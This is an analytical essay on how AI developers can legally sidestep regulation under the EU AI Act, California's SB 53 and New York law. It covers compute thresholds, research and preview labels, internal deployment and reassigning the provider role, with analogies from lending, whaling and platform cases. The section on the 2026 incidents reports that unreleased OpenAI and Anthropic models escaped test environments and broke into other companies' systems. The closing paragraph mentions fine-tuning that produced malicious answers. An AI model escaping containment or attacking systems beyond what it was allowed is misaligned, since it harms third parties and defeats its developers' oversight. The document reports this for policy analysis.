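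The repealed clause had gaps. It covered only students taught by a model above 10^26, so it would not have covered a student's own student. It also defined distillation as producing a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities", which would have let a developer argue that its student was too weak to qualify. A useful part unrelated to distillation would have required large developers to describe how they tested whether running a model with more computational resources made it more dangerous. This addressed extra inference through testing, without converting it into training compute. The final law does not list such tests among the topics a developer's safety framework must cover.

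### Telling technical progress from avoidance

A capable model below a threshold does not by itself show that its developer was avoiding regulation. DeepSeek's limited access to chips and its wish to save money are enough to explain why V3 used little compute. Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek's models as a recent example of a long trend of developers needing less compute for the same capabilities. Similarly, distillation is popular because small models are cheaper to run.

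Evidence of avoidance would be stronger if developers changed their designs when the rule changed, as Nvidia did with its chips in 2022 and 2023. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 and several developers that had been stopping at 9 × 10^24 soon trained models at 9 × 10^25, the old threshold would probably explain why they had stopped at the lower figure. Some of the increase would have happened anyway, since the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. A comparison with developers that do not sell in the EU would help to separate this growth from the effect of the threshold change.

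Economists could also look for an unusual number of models just below the line and a shortage just above it. This works well for taxes, where there are millions of returns, but there are far fewer large AI models and many developers do not publish their compute. The permitted 30% error would make any cluster harder to see. Round budgets or the size of a company's data centre could produce clusters even if no developer was avoiding the threshold.

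When staying below a threshold is expensive, a developer's costs can help show why it did so. If a developer trains a large teacher, uses it only to produce one student, and spends more in total than training an equally good model directly would have cost, saving money cannot explain the choice. A developer that uses the teacher internally or distils ten products from it has an obvious business reason for training it.

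The best evidence that a company deliberately stayed below the threshold would probably come from its own plans. The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's compute before the main training run and to document their assumptions. A plan for 1.2 × 10^25 that fell to 9.8 × 10^24 after a meeting with lawyers would be revealing, especially if engineers had objected. Companies know this and might decide on the number before writing anything down.

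Erben and colleagues recommend investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This could expose developers that under-report their compute, which is evasion rather than arbitrage. But it would also flag the developers with the best engineers, and regulators cannot infer from good performance why a company chose an efficient method.

A model that can help build a weapon is dangerous regardless of why its developer used less compute, but the reason affects the choice of remedy. If developers move work into an uncounted activity, lawmakers can count that activity. If better methods reduce the compute that everyone needs, a complete count will not help, and lawmakers must lower the threshold or rely more on other measures, such as capability tests.

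Counting more compute toward the threshold can also capture models that are no more dangerous than those below it. Under the EU guidelines, a developer that merges two models trained with 6 × 10^24 operations each must report 1.2 × 10^25, but Erben and colleagues note that merging does not raise capabilities in proportion to the combined compute. The developer might then avoid a useful technique to stay below the threshold.

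### The European Commission's review

More efficient training is a reason to lower the EU threshold over time, but the political pressure has been to raise it. When Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, about 20 models appeared to exceed the 10^25 threshold. Erben and colleagues reported that the number would reach the hundreds by 2026 under aggressive projections, although their own forecasts had very wide margins. They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, so that the AI Office could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their study does not represent the Commission's position.

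Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September.

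The review has moved slowly since then. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that made the threshold review a priority for the year but gave less priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. The Commission uses those criteria to designate models below the threshold, so they matter for capable models with low compute. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not yet committed to an update. In September, *Beyond Training* still listed the 10^25 threshold as in force.

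Raising the threshold to 10^26 would free models between the old and new thresholds from the presumption without any action by their developers. Developers of larger models could also avoid the presumption by staying below the new threshold. The student in the earlier example could use more than ten times as much compute before crossing it.

Erben and colleagues consider automatically setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. The threshold would then keep pace with the frontier, but leading developers could influence it through what they disclosed about their own runs. Regular reviews would be harder to manipulate in this way, though companies could time their training and disclosures around them.

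## Labelling use as research, internal testing or preview

A developer can have few duties for a model far above a compute threshold, because many duties start only when it releases the model. Under the EU AI Act, most obligations for general-purpose models begin when the model is placed on the market, meaning first supplied in the EU. A developer can postpone them by arguing that the model is still a research project, an internal tool or a preview, and so has not been released.

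These labels are often accurate. Every product is unfinished for a while, and lawmakers rarely want to regulate laboratory work. The label becomes arbitrage when people already use the product for ordinary purposes. Developers used to earn nothing from a product until they released it. But a frontier model can write its developer's software and help train the next model before any customer sees it, so the developer now gives up less by delaying release.

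### Diagnostic products for research use only

In the United States, manufacturers often need FDA clearance or approval before selling products that laboratories use to test patient samples, such as chemical reagents and DNA sequencers. They don't need it for a product in the laboratory research phase, provided the label carries the words "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures."

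Clinical laboratories can still buy products labelled for research use only. Laboratories built these products into tests they designed themselves, and for decades the FDA chose not to enforce most device rules against such tests. Patients could then receive results from equipment whose maker had never shown the FDA that it was accurate enough for diagnosis.

In June 2010 the FDA wrote to Illumina, which makes DNA-analysis equipment. The agency said the company was knowingly supplying a product labelled for research use to 23andMe and deCODE Genetics, which sold genetic tests to the public. A year later the FDA proposed telling manufacturers not to sell research-only products to laboratories they knew were using them on patients. Critics objected that patients would lose tests with no approved alternative, and the agency dropped the instruction from its final guidance in 2013. It now looks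 at all the circumstances of the sale, such as whether the manufacturer advertises the product's clinical performance or helps a laboratory validate it for diagnosis.

A manufacturer can therefore keep the label when some customers ignore it, but has trouble defending it after helping them do so. This keeps useful tests available but does little to protect patients, who face the same risk of a wrong result whether or not the manufacturer encouraged the laboratory to ignore the label.

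### The whaling judgment of 2014

An international moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in the mid-1980s, but the whaling convention still lets governments issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan issued such permits for JARPA II, an Antarctic programme that began in 2005, and planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, arguing that the programme was commercial whaling labelled as research.

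The court asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its stated scientific aims, without trying to discover what Japanese officials privately wanted. Japan's sale of the meat did not decide the case, because the convention provides for processing the whales.

The judges found little sign that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing, and they could not see how it had arrived at its sample sizes. The catches also differed greatly from the planned numbers. Japan took 103 minke whales in the 2012–13 season and no humpbacks in any season, yet kept the same research aims and targets. Its whalers had killed about 3,600 minke whales under the programme by the time of the judgment, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales. The court held by 12 votes to four that the permits were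 not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them.

A regulator could test an AI company's research label in the same way. Suppose a company says it keeps a model only to study how AI systems deceive people. If 3,000 engineers use the model every day to write code, the study of deception does not explain that much use. A lack of published papers would be weaker evidence against an AI company than against a whaling programme, because AI companies keep much genuine research secret. The judgment interprets a treaty on whaling, so European courts could borrow its reasoning but would not have to.

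Japan responded with a new research programme that had a quota of 333 minke whales a year. In 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission and resumed openly commercial whaling in its own waters.

### Two research exemptions in the AI Act

Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts AI systems and models that their developers built specifically for scientific research and development and put into service solely for that purpose. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, gives the example of a model that Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute built to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies, but a general chatbot does not qualify just because a biologist uses it. The exemption continues while scientists use the system or model every day, and it also covers the output.

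Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service, even if the developer is working on a commercial product. According to the text reproduced by ETO AGORA, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company developing an exam-marking product could therefore rely on Article 2(8) while it tries the software on old essays, but it could never rely on Article 2(6).

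It can be hard to distinguish research from real-world use. For example, a hospital might run a diagnostic system on current patients' scans but hide the results from their doctors, so that the system operates in a working hospital without affecting treatment. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* warns that such unclear boundaries create "potential for misuse". According to Interoperable Europe, an EU platform for public administrations, stakeholders have asked the Commission for clearer guidance on the exemptions, particularly for pre-clinical research and medical products.

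The exemptions can also fail to cover people who are plainly doing research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) points out that academics routinely publish models and code with their papers, and that this may bring them under the Act. A university group could therefore take on legal duties by sharing its work, while a company with a much more capable model avoids them by keeping it in-house.

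### Whether the Act covers internal systems

Internal deployment means a developer uses a model or system only within its own organisation, and it may be temporary. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. According to a report by the evaluation group METR, cited by Pistillo, companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average in early 2026. The AI Act does not state whether it covers internal deployment.

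An American company might give a new coding agent to 3,000 employees, 200 of them in Dublin, but to no customers. Pistillo finds four ways the EU AI Act could apply to the agent as an AI system.

The most direct ground for applying the Act is "putting into service", which the Act defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The company has supplied the agent to its Dublin staff, and the definition of an AI system does not require users to be customers. The company could also count as a deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority and has staff in the EU. If only the American staff ran the agent but sent its results to Dublin, the Act's rule on output used in the Union could apply.

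The fourth route treats internal use as placing on the market. The Act defines placing on the market as a first supply for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity". Another EU law, on products linked to deforestation, counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. Pistillo concedes that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the words. It would also leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

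The first three routes are more convincing, but a company could avoid them by keeping both the agent and its output out of Europe. They may also have little effect on their own, because a coding agent is not normally a high-risk system and the rules on large-scale risks apply only to models.

### Whether the Act covers internal models

The argument that the Act doesn't cover internal use is stronger for models than for systems. The Act's scope provision mentions putting into service only for AI systems, and it covers general-purpose models when they are placed on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. On a literal reading, the company could use its model internally for years without becoming subject to the rules for models.

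Pistillo's best reply relies on Recital 97. When a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the recital treats the model as placed on the market. The coding agent is a system, and the company puts it into service by giving it to the Dublin staff, so the model inside counts as on the market. If training the model took more than 10^25 operations, the presumption of systemic risk applies. Only a model not built into such a system would fall outside the recital, and it would be much less useful for work.

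He also argues that the opposite reading would distort enforcement, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on narrow models but not those built on general-purpose models, which are usually more capable and potentially more dangerous.

One objection is that a recital cannot override an article. Pistillo makes this point himself when he rejects a broad reading of a different recital on research. His use of Recital 97 is easier to defend because that recital explains what "placed on the market" means, but a court might still find that the article's wording rules out his reading.

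Recital 97 creates a further difficulty, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The duties for models do not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that summarises staff meetings would probably qualify. A model that writes the code for a product the company sells seems essential to that product. A model that helps train a successor is harder to classify, because the company may not have decided whether to sell the successor.

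Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, has already helped make the company's data centres and its training of those models more efficient. The company could describe such work as research and claim the exemption in Article 2(6). Recital 25 distinguishes scientific from "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither.

Pistillo borrows the distinction between scientific and product-oriented research from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. In REACH, scientific research is done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, training a small model to behave deceptively so that researchers can study it would be scientific research, while making better use of the chips that train commercial models would be product-oriented.

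The analogy is more useful for judging purpose than scale. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and still scientific, and the EU's data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific research. Purpose can be ambiguous too, because a study of how a model works may later improve a product. But most frontier models should fall outside the research exemption because developers build them for many uses, which doesn't fit the words "specifically" and "sole".

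Article 2(6) may leave a gap because it refers to "AI systems or AI models". A company could put a general-purpose model inside a system built only for science and claim that the system's purpose is enough to exempt the model. Pistillo regards it as an open question whether this claim would succeed.

He reads the Article 2(8) exemption as ending at internal deployment rather than public release. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page suggests otherwise, since it describes the exemption as covering work before a system or model "is released on the market". But that page is only a summary and cannot settle the law.

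Providers of systemic-risk models must also assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. This duty helps with models that a company eventually sells. But if Pistillo's wider reading is wrong, a developer could avoid most of the duties by never selling its most capable model and using it only to build others.

### California's SB 53 and internal use

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from "the internal use of its frontier models". The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of that risk. The coding agent's maker could not avoid these duties by having no customers or by keeping the model out of Dublin.

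SB 53's coverage is explicit but narrow. A catastrophic risk under the law involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. An internal model that unfairly selected staff for dismissal would fall outside these provisions. Even an agent that broke into another company's computers might not cause a reportable "critical safety incident" if nobody was hurt, unless it had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. SB 53 also relies largely on what developers put in their own frameworks, whereas the AI Act, if it applies, lets the Commission evaluate a model directly.

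### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left a test environment without human direction and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Both developers had told the European Commission before making the incidents public, according to Foo's Reuters report *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office's enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August.

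Nothing in these accounts suggests that either company called its work testing to avoid the AI Act. But the incidents raised the practical question of how far the testing exemption extends. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. This goes further than Pistillo, who would apply the Act to a model once staff use it for their work but exempt any testing before then.

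Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that a case-by-case approach was "not enough for legal certainty". In his view, lawmakers would have to update the Act if the exemption was broad enough to cover a model that had escaped.

MLex reported that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies by early September. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) notes that the Commission did not name the recipients and that its questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. These first requests therefore do not show that the Commission suspected any particular company of a breach. On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

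Five days later, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Constantin (*‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026), the AI Office had sent both companies requests after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) recounts a dispute, reported by Euronews, over whether the EU AI Act applies when an agent escapes during testing. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service because it escaped during a test. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable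 if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers there.

Scannell has the better argument on the wording. Putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, and an escape is neither a supply nor intended. The exception for real-world testing does not fit easily either, because that exception is designed for planned trials with human participants. The official's argument is stronger on the law's purpose. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act could not create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent operating in the real world.

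The Commission may not need to treat an escape as a release. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument would work best if the escaped model was a later version of one already on sale, because the Commission would count the two as one model and the duty to assess its risks would already apply. The argument would be much harder to use against an entirely new model.

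On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. An investigation could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual turnover, but the Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

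### Experimental, non-frontier and limited releases

A developer can also make a model available to the public without calling the release a full launch. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model and called it its most intelligent so far. Within days, anyone could use it for free in the Gemini app, but Google had not yet published a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests.

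Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that an experimental release was meant to gather feedback before a full launch. She said Google had already tested the model's safety and would publish the model card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. The experimental label described Google's plans but did not limit who could use the model, so the delay in publishing safety information affected the public much as it would have after an ordinary launch.

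OpenAI used a different label that April. It released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card, its name for a similar safety document. A spokesperson said there would be none because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". The company's safety staff later explained that the model did not surpass OpenAI's o3 in intelligence or introduce new ways of interacting with it. That is a reasonable ground for doing less new testing but a weaker one for publishing no system card, because GPT-4.1 was much better at coding than GPT-4o, the model many customers were replacing.

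No AI-specific law required either document at the time, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and SB 53 took effect later. But both companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 that included publishing reports on significant new models. Those commitments applied to models more powerful overall than the industry's existing frontier, so OpenAI's description of GPT-4.1 could place it outside them. Google could not easily say the same of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the company's explanation concerned the timing of the report.

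Some releases described as limited in 2026 really were limited. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, including large technology companies. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that defenders should have time to repair their systems first. It still published a detailed system card. OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on security work, only to vetted defenders.

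These restrictions did more than change a label, because they reduced the number of people who could misuse the models, but they did not necessarily remove legal duties. SB 53 was in force by then, and it requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model. Deployment includes making the model available to third parties for their own use. The table compares the stages of release under the two laws.

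| Stage | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing before anyone uses the model for work | Article 2(8) exempts it, but risk duties can cover this stage for a systemic-risk model | The safety framework of a large developer applies |
| Staff use the model for work | Disputed | Large developers must manage catastrophic risk |
| Outside experts evaluate the model | Uncertain | No transparency report if evaluation or development is the main purpose |
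| Selected customers use the model | Duties probably start if a customer is in the EU | Transparency report due for a new frontier model |
| Anyone can use an "experimental" version | Duties start if people in the EU can use it | Transparency report due for a new frontier model |

The word "experimental" would not have helped Google much under either law, because the AI Act covers free products as well as paid ones and neither law has a separate category for previews. The label "not a frontier model" would help only if it were accurate under the legal definition, which in California depends on training compute rather than on whether the company has a more intelligent model.

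"Evaluation" is probably the easiest label to abuse. A developer could give a model to 50 companies, call them testers and ask for occasional feedback while they use it in their businesses. California officials would then have to establish the arrangement's main purpose. They could look for the same things as the judges in the whaling case, such as a test plan, a reason for having 50 participants and results that the developer used. If the testers paid, that would suggest, but not prove, that they were customers.

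If regulators treated every small release as a full launch, a developer that wants a few hospitals or banks to find faults in a model first might decide that the paperwork is not worth it and release the model to everyone at once. Or it might keep the model for its own staff, where the EU's duties are least certain.

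## Placing another party in the regulated role

A law has to specify who must comply with it, such as the provider of an AI system or the lender on a loan. A firm can avoid the duties without changing its product if another party formally holds that role. The other party may be exempt or too small to comply. Sometimes the duties apply to nobody because no party in the chain fits the definition.

### Rent-a-bank lending

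Illinois caps interest on consumer loans at 36% a year. But federal law generally lets a bank charge borrowers in other states whatever rate its home state allows, and Utah sets no fixed cap. A company that is not a bank lacks this privilege but can use a bank's, through an arrangement critics call rent-a-bank. The company advertises the loans, chooses borrowers with its own software and collects the repayments. A Utah bank signs the contracts and supplies the money, then sells most of its interest in each loan to the company a few days later. The bank earns a fee, the company takes nearly all the profit and loss, and a borrower in Illinois may owe 150% interest a year.

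Courts and regulators have responded with the "true lender" test. Under this test, the lender is usually the party with the predominant economic interest in the loan, regardless of the name on the contract. In 2014 West Virginia's highest court upheld a ruling against CashCall, a California company that marketed loans from a South Dakota bank. CashCall bought the loans within days and had agreed to indemnify the bank against losses, so the courts treated CashCall as the lender.

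Banks have a serious objection to this test. They routinely sell ordinary mortgages, and if a buyer could turn out to be the real lender, nobody would know at signing which state's law governed the loan. In 2020 a federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, tried to remove this uncertainty with a rule that made a bank the lender if the contract named it or if it supplied the money. The rule was easy to apply, but it also let a company obtain the exemption by doing little more than getting a bank to sign the contract. Congress repealed the rule in June 2021.

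Illinois had by then written the economic test into its statute. A company counts as the lender if it holds the predominant economic interest in the loans, or if it markets them and has a right to buy them. Without the second condition, a company could avoid counting as the lender by leaving the bank with just over half of the risk, and keep the rest of the arrangement.

### Uber and Airbnb

Uber and Airbnb argued that their drivers and hosts supplied the regulated service and that the companies merely introduced them to customers. EU law protects online intermediaries from many national licensing rules, so this argument, if accepted, could free the companies from those rules.

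In December 2017, the EU's Court of Justice rejected Uber's attempt to place its drivers in the regulated role. The case concerned UberPop, through which private drivers in Barcelona carried passengers in their own cars without a taxi licence. The court found that these drivers would not have offered rides without the app. Uber also set at least the maximum fare, collected the payment and passed on the driver's share, and could exclude drivers whose cars or conduct fell short. The court therefore concluded that Uber had "decisive influence" over the rides and was providing a transport service, which national governments could license.

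Two years later the court accepted the argument for Airbnb, after a French tourism association complained that the company was acting as an estate agent without a licence. Hosts could already find guests through estate agents and classified advertisements. Airbnb offered them a tool for estimating rent but did not set or cap what they charged, and its searchable list of homes was useful in its own right.

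Uber and Airbnb differed mainly in whether the platform controlled the price and whether the underlying service existed without it. Airbnb also handled payments and could remove listings, so those facts alone cannot explain why Uber lost. In a 2020 judgment that fits this reading, the court classed a Romanian taxi app as an intermediary. The app found passengers for drivers who already had licences, and it did not set their fares.

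By the same reasoning, an AI developer that can change or withdraw a customer's model at any moment resembles Uber more than a developer that has published its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) does. But the AI Act assigns roles mainly by who developed the product and whose name is on it, not by a general test of control.

### When Article 25 moves the provider's role

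Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that commissions a model from a contractor and sells it remains the provider. If a consortium commissions the model, the provider is usually the coordinator. The members could choose a coordinator with few assets, but the Commission could instead treat the consortium itself as the provider.

Deployers normally have much lighter duties than providers. Under Article 25, however, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk.

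Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a retailer that buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later feeds it attendance records to assess existing staff for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. These changes probably make the retailer the provider. The retailer's status is less clear if it only adjusts the scoring weights in the vendor's own settings.

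A change is not substantial if the vendor planned for it in the original conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. Schnurr points out that this gives vendors a strategic choice. They can have a wide range of changes assessed in advance and remain responsible for them, or have only a narrow use assessed, which makes their customers more likely to become providers when they adapt the product.

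Narrow terms of use can also shift duties to customers. When a customer becomes the provider under Article 25, the original provider no longer has that role for the system but normally has to cooperate and share the necessary information. It does not have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. Suppose the terms of the hiring assistant from the earlier example forbid recruitment, and an employer uses it to shortlist candidates anyway. The employer then owes the full high-risk duties without a right to the documents that would help it comply. However, if the vendor advertises the assistant for hiring despite its terms, hiring may still count as one of the vendor's intended purposes.

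Some firms have already taken positions of this kind. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Unique AI, a Swiss company whose platform lets banks and insurers build AI agents on OpenAI's models. Based on a law firm's opinion, the company regards itself as a distributor rather than a provider in its usual arrangement with clients, partly because it does not alter the models and excludes high-risk uses.

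A company that leaves a model unaltered has a good argument that it is not the model's provider, but it may still be the provider of the system built on that model. *General-purpose AI models*, by the international law firm CMS, concludes that a company is the system's provider if it builds someone else's model into a chatbot and sells the chatbot under its own brand. Unique AI's platform seems close to that case. Whether the company is a provider matters less while its clients avoid high-risk uses, because the heaviest duties would not apply to a provider either. Endal and colleagues describe another company that sells chatbots based on GPT-4. It excludes high-risk uses by technical means as well as in its usage policy, which is more convincing than relying on a contract alone.

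In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg argue that a firm that names its chatbot after itself, as in "PromptCompany-GPT", should count as the provider of the underlying model because it lends the model its reputation. They add that a fantasy name such as "UnicornGPT" would be enough to avoid this.

### The one-third rule for modified models

Article 25 covers high-risk systems, but the Act does not specify when a downstream modifier becomes the provider of a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indication is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in "exceptional circumstances".

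For an ordinary model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it documents its own changes and training data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and the new provider must meet all the systemic-risk duties.

Suppose a hypothetical model was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, a third of which is 10^25. One company adds 0.6 × 10^25 and passes the result to a second company, which adds the same amount. Each stays below the one-third threshold, although together they have used 1.2 × 10^25. Each has also added more than the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos treated as the mark of a real improvement.

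The guidelines do not cover models modified by several parties in turn. The law firm Orrick's briefing *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines also leave open whether repeated changes by one company are counted together, and advises companies to keep track of the total.

The first version of the rule would have covered both companies. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), published that April, set a fixed cutoff for systemic-risk models at a third of the 10^25 threshold, regardless of the original model's size. The final guidelines use that cutoff only when a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute.

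| Situation | Line for becoming the provider | Does a modifier using 0.6 × 10^25 cross it? |
|---|---|---|
| The modifier knows the original took 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | No |
| The second modifier treats the model it received, at 3.6 × 10^25, as the original | 1.2 × 10^25 | No |
| The modifier cannot find out or estimate the original's compute | About 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| April 2025 draft | About 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes |

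A modifier that learns how large the original model was can therefore avoid the provider's role by staying below the threshold. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. This is a fair technical reason, but the threshold lets modifiers use the most compute on the largest models before they take on any duties.

The draft also had a rule for models whose training was divided between companies. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and an independent company adds 2 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25, which exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. Under the draft, the second company would have owed the systemic-risk duties if it could reasonably be expected to know the first company's figure. Hacker and Holweg, writing about the draft, praised this rule for stopping companies from avoiding the duties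 by splitting up development. The final guidelines omit it. The second company used less than a third of the original compute, so it is probably not a provider, and the first company's own model never reached the threshold.

The Commission could still act in both examples, because the one-third figure is only indicative and a smaller modification can change a model significantly. The rule for modifiers also applies only to companies that are not working on the original provider's behalf, so a developer cannot split a training run between its own contractors. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's interface, control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding which of them modified it. The text leaves these chains possible, but no cases are known so far. The Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications might meet the one-third criterion.

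### Open-source releases

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it does not have to appoint a representative there either. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. These exemptions do not apply to systemic-risk models.

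The European Commission interprets "open-source" strictly. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A licence limited to research does not qualify, and neither does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Meta calls its Llama models open source, but their licences contain such a clause for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so on this reading the models do not qualify. A developer also loses the exemption if people can use the model only on the developer's website and have to pay or see advertisements there. It can still sell optional support or a premium version without losing the exemption.

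Open release makes it harder to keep track of who is responsible for a modified model. Orrick infers that below the one-third threshold, responsibility probably stays with the original provider. But the Act does not require modifiers to tell that provider what they changed. A commercial developer can use contracts to impose reporting duties, audit rights and limits on fine-tuning. An open-source developer that demanded the same could lose its exemption, because the exemption allows only proportionate safety restrictions in the licence.

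### Excluding the EU market

A developer can also avoid the provider's role by excluding the EU from its model's market. If it supplies a model to a company abroad, and that company sells a product containing the model in the EU, the European Commission normally treats the developer as the model's provider. But if the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", and the exclusion covers the model's use in other companies' products, the company that brings the product to the EU becomes the model's provider.

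Meta's terms for Llama 4, released in April 2025, withhold the licence from people and companies based in the EU but let Europeans use products that contain the models. By the Commission's standard this exclusion looks incomplete, since an American company could still build Llama 4 into a product for European customers, and Meta would then probably remain the provider. The terms are weak evidence that Meta was trying to escape the AI Act, because it was in a dispute with European regulators over training on personal data when it began excluding the EU in 2024.

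A full exclusion is ordinary market withdrawal if the developer really gives up its European business. It becomes avoision if the developer knowingly earns fees from European use through a reseller. The reseller could then be responsible for a systemic-risk model that it did not train and cannot evaluate. The guidelines do not specify what a developer must do when it learns that customers are ignoring the exclusion.

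### The $500 million revenue test

The heaviest duties in California and New York apply only to developers whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large company can't avoid this test by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary that sells nothing, because both laws add the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner. A laboratory with no revenue is still a large developer if its parent earns $40 billion.

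The affiliate rule is less effective against alliances. Suppose a laboratory earns $200 million on its own, and a cloud company owns 30% of it, supplies all its chips and resells its models. The laboratory is a large developer only if the cloud company controls it, and California's law sets no percentage for control.

Investment does not count as revenue under SB 53. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. If a developer like this trained a frontier model and used it only internally, it would have to report critical safety incidents but would avoid the duties that apply only to large developers, including those on internal use. The revenue test spares small companies paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's model is.

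### Vanishing responsibility and small modifiers

Hacker and Holweg describe how a chain of companies can leave nobody responsible. In their example, an organisation fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech, using little compute. If the fine-tuning does not make the organisation a provider, it has no duty to assess the new risks. The original provider did not do the fine-tuning and may not know about it. The deployer duties for high-risk systems do not apply either, because a hateful chatbot is not in a high-risk category.

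The gap is somewhat smaller than this suggests. The original provider of a model with systemic risk must assess such risks throughout the model's life. The Commission holds those who make large changes to a model responsible because, it reasons, the original provider could not have foreseen the effects. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes. Any developer that publishes its weights can predict that someone will train the model on hateful text. But predicting this is a poor substitute for testing the modified model, and a provider whose model is below the systemic-risk level does not have to do either.

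Compute is also a bad guide to how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a tiny amount of training. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

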